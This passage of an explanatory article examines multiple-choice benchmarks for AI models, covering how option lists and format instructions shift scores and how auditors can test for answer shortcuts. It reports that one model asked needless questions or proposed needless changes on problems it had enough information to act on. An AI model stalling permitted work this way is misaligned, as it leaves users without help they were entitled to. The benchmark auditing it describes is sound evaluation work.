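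The last column shows how well each model would do if it chose correctly whenever it could produce the answer, and guessed blindly on the rest:

| Model | Produced a fully correct reply | Chose the correct reply | Expected with blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.8% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.5% | 83.1% | 90.6% |

Giving Gemini a list of options raised its score by about as much as lucky guesses would. It solved 25 problems only when it could choose from the list and 12 only when it had to produce the answer, a net gain of 13. Astra solved 32 more problems with the list than without it. It gained 33 on problems about rent limits and other constraints and one on problems where the group's goal was uncertain, but lost two on problems where a preference was missing.

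Claude did worse when it was given a list of options than when it had to produce its own. With the list, it got 57 problems right that it had missed without it, but missed 104 that it had got right. On the 540 problems where it had enough information to act, it asked a needless question or proposed a needless change 174 times with the list and 89 times without it. A sensible-looking question on the list may have made asking seem more appropriate.

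These differences are much smaller than the drops of 20 or 30 points that other researchers found when they removed the options from exam questions. One likely reason is that the producing version gave the models a lot of help. It supplied all the facts and listed the kinds of step available: acting, asking about a preference, asking about the goal, or changing a constraint. The models had to work out the details, but they didn't have to come up with the idea of asking. The problems were also small, with no more than eight people or options on a side.

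The instructions about format mattered far more than the list did. On 2,160 problems, Li and colleagues compared their original instructions with a version that spelled out each field of the reply, and with a third that also asked for evidence, such as the best apartment under each possible preference. These are the shares of fully correct replies:

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
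|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8% | 50.8% | 32.2% |
| Every field spelled out | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.1% |
| Fields spelled out, with evidence | 97.5% | 97.0% | 91.8% |

With the original instructions, Astra would have scored about 51% when producing answers and 98% when choosing them. Nearly all of that gap would have come from unclear instructions. In the full set of 4,320 problems, Astra correctly recognised all 720 that required a change to the constraints, but it got no credit for them because it left out a field that the original wording hadn't clearly requested.

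Clearer instructions also improved the decisions. Astra chose the right kind of step on 94.6% of problems, up from 92.6%, and on 97.6% when it also had to give evidence. Asking for evidence probably made the models do a check they had been skipping, because working out the best apartment under each possible preference shows whether the missing preference matters. When it gave evidence, Astra did as well as when it chose from four replies.

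### Grading open answers

Strict format checks can make a result meaningless. Li and colleagues also tested whether models could finish a task after asking a question and getting a reply. Astra finished 535 of 540 tasks, while Gemini finished only 6. Gemini had wrapped 501 of its first responses in the marks programmers use to set off code, and the grading program rejected them without checking their contents. Most of Gemini's attempts therefore ended before it received the information it had asked for. A selection benchmark leaves much less room for formatting errors because a model only has to return a letter.

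Graders can also disagree about what deserves credit. When Hosseini and colleagues asked which of two pairs of items someone would prefer, models picked a pair in a few replies but stated the assumption behind the choice. A strict grader marks these replies wrong because the question has no definite answer, but a user might find them more helpful than a refusal. Accepting them would have raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 3% to 20%. No model would have scored above 23%, so the choice of grader doesn't change the conclusion here, but it could if there were more such replies.

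Open tasks also spare the model some decisions. CRAFT-MD's instructions tell it to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, and to finish with a diagnosis. They don't tell it to consider whether the patient needs treatment before the diagnosis is certain. In Pei and colleagues' experiment, the models received an exact description of the scene and the simulation paused while they thought, whereas a working robot has to interpret camera images while its surroundings keep changing.

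When a model fails an open task, the score alone doesn't show which step went wrong. In CRAFT-MD, a model that names the wrong disease gets the same score whether or not it asked useful questions. Johri and colleagues could separate poor questioning from poor diagnosis only because they also gave the models the case summary and had medical experts check in some of the conversations whether the models had asked about the right things.

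## How can a selection benchmark be checked for shortcuts?

An auditor can check a selection benchmark for shortcuts by changing the list, the labels or the question, one at a time, and recording how the score changes. Researchers can use the same method to find the step that went wrong when a model fails an open task. No single change exposes every shortcut. Hiding the question, for example, won't reveal that a model is trying each option in a formula. An audit therefore needs several checks, and it makes sense to begin with the ones that are easiest to run.

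### Stating the claim

The easiest check is to write down what the score is meant to show. A claim that the model can diagnose a patient, rather than pick the diagnosis from four options, needs a free-response test. The auditor should also record whether the deployed system will get a list, where that list will come from, and whether it will always include a correct option.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only about half of the benchmark papers discussed whether their benchmark measures what it should. It offers a checklist for addressing this question.

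### Reading the questions

*A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) compiles 31 rules for exam writers from 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. Under the rules relevant to shortcuts, options should be about equally long and similar in content and grammar, and they shouldn't overlap. The position of the correct answer should vary. Writers should avoid absurd options, words such as "always" and "never", options that echo the question, and pairs of options that hint at the correct answer. The TruthfulQA question about "Puff the Magic Dragon" breaks this last rule, because "weed" and "marijuana" mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer.

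These rules were written for teachers, and *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, a later review, describes their usefulness as still questionable. A question that breaks a rule is worth checking, but the broken rule doesn't prove that models exploit the flaw.

A program can check some rules, such as the one about length. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), which generates questions about brain scans, rejects a question if the key is longer than the distractors by more than four words or 15%. A limit on long keys alone would miss the cue in HaluEval QA, where the right answers are much shorter than the wrong ones. *EgoTools* (2026), a video benchmark, limits how much longer or shorter the key can be and also reports the average difference across all questions, which is close to zero. The average matters because even a small difference is a usable cue if it is always in the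 same direction.

For the other rules, *BenchMarker* uses language models as judges, checking each question against 19 rules from education research. HellaSwag's questions broke 44% of the rules on average. On questions from AI benchmarks, though, the best single model agreed with human annotators only 82% of the time, and a judge that always answered "no flaw" would have agreed 74% of the time. Checking 1,000 questions also takes 19,000 judgements.

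Writing errors can change a ranking even when they don't create shortcuts. Removing questions with two or more errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first among ten models, while removing the same number of questions at random moved it only to second. Removing the questions flagged for shortcuts didn't change the ranking.

### Scoring without the ability

Next, the auditor looks for ways to score well without solving the problems. Some need no language model, such as always choosing the longest option, the most common letter or the option that shares the most words with the question. On 1,000 four-option questions, a rule unrelated to the right answer should usually score between about 22% and 28%. About one in twenty such rules will fall outside that range by luck, so a promising rule needs a second test on new questions. *MS-Exam-Gen* trains a simple classifier on the form of the options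 and tests it on topics absent from its training data.

The choices-only test comes next, preferably with several strong models, because one may find clues that another misses. A high score doesn't always mean the questions have shortcuts, since models can sometimes infer a question from its choices. *BenchMarker* counts a question as having a shortcut only if models pick the correct answer without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was. On TruthfulQA, the second condition cut the share of questions counted as having shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

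The true share is probably in between. A long answer can reveal the question, so a model that chose the answer for its wording could still write a matching question afterwards.

### Moving and relabelling the options

Shuffling the options shows whether a model favours certain positions. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) measured this preference by giving models prompts with no content and recording which positions they chose. When they put MMLU's correct answers in the positions that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, the model's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. That is a worst case, and spreading the correct answers evenly over all positions gives a fairer estimate of the model's ability.

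In *ABCD*, Nowak and colleagues also tested 13 open models on five real benchmarks, using the format from their experiment with random words. They marked every option with an identical dash, moved the correct answer to each position in turn, and had the models answer with an option's full text. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings, then found the option closest to each reply.

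The results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, show how this works. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy was:

| Answer format | Original order | Lowest in any order | Highest in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 74.3% | 74.3% | 88.5% |
| Dashes and full text | 72.2% | 70.8% | 74.0% |

When the researchers moved the correct answer to a different position, they also moved it to that position in the solved examples before each question. The model could copy this pattern and gain up to 14 points when the options were marked with letters, but it gained less than two points when they were marked with dashes.

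Across all models and benchmarks, the protocol cut the variance between orders to about a third. It added about 3% to the running time in the one case the researchers timed.

On MMLU-Pro, however, the variance hardly changed on average. Even with dashes, GPT-OSS-20B scored 54.0% in the original order and as low as 39.4% in another. The protocol removes the labels but not the positions. It also leaves the options visible, so a model can still answer by elimination or by picking the odd one out.

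NonsenseQA, the set of random-word questions from the same paper, checks the test set-up instead of the benchmark. An auditor runs it with the prompt, examples and answer format planned for the real test. A score well above 25% means the set-up gives away answers. With letters, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4% and a small DeepSeek model 69.2%. With dashes and full text, they averaged 54.0% and 27.3%, so the protocol fixed the problem for the DeepSeek model but not for GPT-OSS-20B. Nowak and colleagues publish a program that generates new questions, because developers could train models on a fixed set.

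The paper's text gives scores of around 25% for all the models when they answered with letters and the keys kept their original random positions, but its detailed results list scores from 34% to 99% for the same condition.

### Asking the same question in seven ways

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, tested whether a model's answer stays the same when the format changes. They gave 11 models medical questions from three benchmarks in seven forms:

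- the ordinary multiple-choice question
- the key always in position D
- no labels
- Roman numerals as labels
- an instruction to select the three incorrect options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the key
- no options at all

Two scores combine the results from all seven forms of each question. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model gets right in every form, and ReCon is the share on which its answer stays the same, right or wrong.

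| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that high accuracy hides low reliability, but most of GPT-5-mini's shortfall comes from just one of the seven forms, in which "None of the provided options" replaces the correct answer. The model scored 64.1% on that form, its worst result. ReAcc counts only the questions a model gets right in all seven forms, so it can't exceed the worst score, and GPT-5-mini's ReAcc was only 6 points below that limit. The change is substantial because it takes the right answer off the list. An auditor would learn more from seven separate scores than from the combined one.

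The researchers also ran each form only once and left the reasoning models at their default settings, which usually include some randomness, so some answers might have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. Running the ordinary form several times would show how many answers change without a change in wording.

Consistent answers don't rule out shortcuts either. Nowak and colleagues found that most models were more consistent with letters than with dashes, which they attribute to models following the pattern in the examples every time.

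### Changing the distractors

Replacing the distractors with absurd ones helps find broken questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* uses unrelated city names, which should make the key obvious. If models still get a question wrong, a person checks it for problems such as a wrong key or ambiguous wording. The replacement itself causes some of these failures, so a failure doesn't prove that the question is broken.

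Retesting a model with harder distractors shows how much its score depended on weak ones. An easy way to get harder distractors is to mix each question's options with those of other questions, as Eltahir and colleagues did to make shared lists. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8% with ordinary lists and 88.6% with shared ones, while Google's open model Gemma 4 26B fell from 72.5% to 51.8%, so the gap between them grew from 17 points to 37.

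An answer borrowed from one question may also be right for another. The researchers therefore had three models look for a second right answer in each list, and flagged a question if two of them found one. They then compared the results with and without the flagged questions.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A check that takes more work is to have the model answer a sample of the questions without options. The auditor first has to leave out questions that can't be answered without their options, and the share of these varies a lot between exams. In *ReMedQA*, GPT-4.1 classified 1,259 of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam as suitable for use without options, but only about 3,000 of 4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams.

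Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 suitable questions with four options each. A model answers every question with and without options, and another model grades the free responses by answer matching. The benchmark and all its results are invented:

| | Right without options | Wrong without options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 550 | 270 | 820 |
| Wrong with options | 30 | 150 | 180 |
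| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The model scores 82% with options and 58% without them. The 82% measures how well it chooses from lists like these, so it is the right figure for a system that will be given such lists. Anyone who plans to use the model without a list should rely on the 58%, provided the grading is reliable.

The difference is 24 points. Only the 300 questions with different results in the two formats contribute to it. If b questions are right only with options and c only without them, the standard error over n questions is

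√[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n].

The standard error here is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 21 to 27 points. This supports the claim that showing the options substantially raised this model's score on questions of this kind. With 200 questions and the same proportions, the interval would be about 17 to 31 points.

Guessing could explain part of the 24-point gap, so the gap does not show that the model used a shortcut on 24% of the questions. Of the 420 questions that the model missed without options, blind guessing would get a quarter, or 105, right. The model got 270 right with options, which is 165 more. Subtracting the 30 questions that it got right only without options leaves 135, so the gap after adjusting for guessing is 13.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 16 points.

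So blind guessing doesn't fully explain the difference. The remaining 13.5 points could come from shortcuts, recognising answers or grading mistakes. Suppose the auditor rereads 100 of the 270 free responses marked wrong and finds that 15 were right. If the rest were misgraded at the same rate, about 40 of the 270 were right, the free-response score rises to 62% and the adjusted gap shrinks to about 10.5 points.

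The 30 questions that the model got right only without options are also worth checking. The distractors may be misleading, the grader may have been too lenient, or the model's answers may vary between attempts.

### Mistakes in the audit

Audits can also have bugs. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe several that they found in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They had changed the option labels, but the scoring program built its own prompts without the new labels. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias, every relabelled prompt was identical to the original, so relabelling could not have changed the scores.

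An earlier version of their program found a readable answer in only 44% of one model's replies to TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong. Another mistake was to resample the original and altered questions separately when estimating uncertainty. This ignores the pairing and makes the interval too wide. In the invented example, the interval would be about 20 to 28 points instead of 21 to 27.

An auditor can catch such bugs by comparing the prompts before and after each change and counting the unreadable replies. The auditor can also test the audit by planting a shortcut, such as an asterisk on every correct option, and checking whether the audit detects it.

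A result in *SCOPE* shows why these checks matter. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.1% on MMLU without labels, 64.6% with the options shuffled, and 23.8% with both changes. Jeong and colleagues take the last figure as evidence that the model could no longer use shortcuts. But 23.8% is about chance, and the models in *ABCD* scored far higher with unlabelled, reordered options, so a fault in matching replies to options seems a more likely explanation.

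### What repairs cost

Deleting every question that a model can answer from the options alone is the obvious repair, but it also removes sound questions that the model answered using real knowledge and others that it got right by luck. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 four-option questions right when shown only the options. If it identified the correct answer from the options 200 times and guessed on the other 800, the remaining 200 right answers were lucky. Half of the deleted questions would then contain no clue that the model could use.

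That model would score zero on the remaining questions in the same test, simply because the auditor had removed all the ones it got right. The remaining questions might still contain clues that another model can use, as Ovcharov found after filtering the Ukrainian exam. Deleting only the questions that a model gets right in every order of the options would keep most of those it guessed correctly by luck, but it takes more runs.

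Rewriting the distractors can introduce new faults. *BenchMarker* flagged implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU's questions and 17% of MMLU-Pro's, and more than one right answer in 10% of MMLU's and 22% of MMLU-Pro's. For example, one MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The correct answer is listed as "zero", but one of the distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing.

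Language models are not yet reliable at fixing such errors. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to correct the writing errors in TruthfulQA questions, the share with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten questions had a new error, so an auditor has to repeat the checks after each repair.

### What to publish with the score

*TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark about data that change over time, warns that multiple-choice scores from different datasets are not directly comparable, because the distractors differ. A benchmark's makers should therefore report who or what wrote the distractors, how closely the distractors resemble the key, how many options each question has and how they checked for second right answers. If a search program supplied the options, they should also say whether they added the key when the search missed it. Next to the main score, they can give the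 chance level, the choices-only score and the free-response score on the same questions.

Benchmark developers should also account for the questions they removed. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a collection of Taiwanese exam questions, started with 629,343 questions and published 255,854. It lists the number removed by reason, including 265,736 reprints of earlier questions and 6,113 questions that depended on a figure. It also reports that two early versions of a filter meant to remove English-language questions deleted 18,634 valid medical questions because their answer options contained English terms. Balepur and colleagues suggest recording errors and corrections like these in a data card, a short document published with the dataset.

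Publishing the model's result on every question in each format lets others check the comparison. From the scores of 82% and 58% alone, a reader can't tell whether there were 30 questions or none that the model got right without options but wrong with them.
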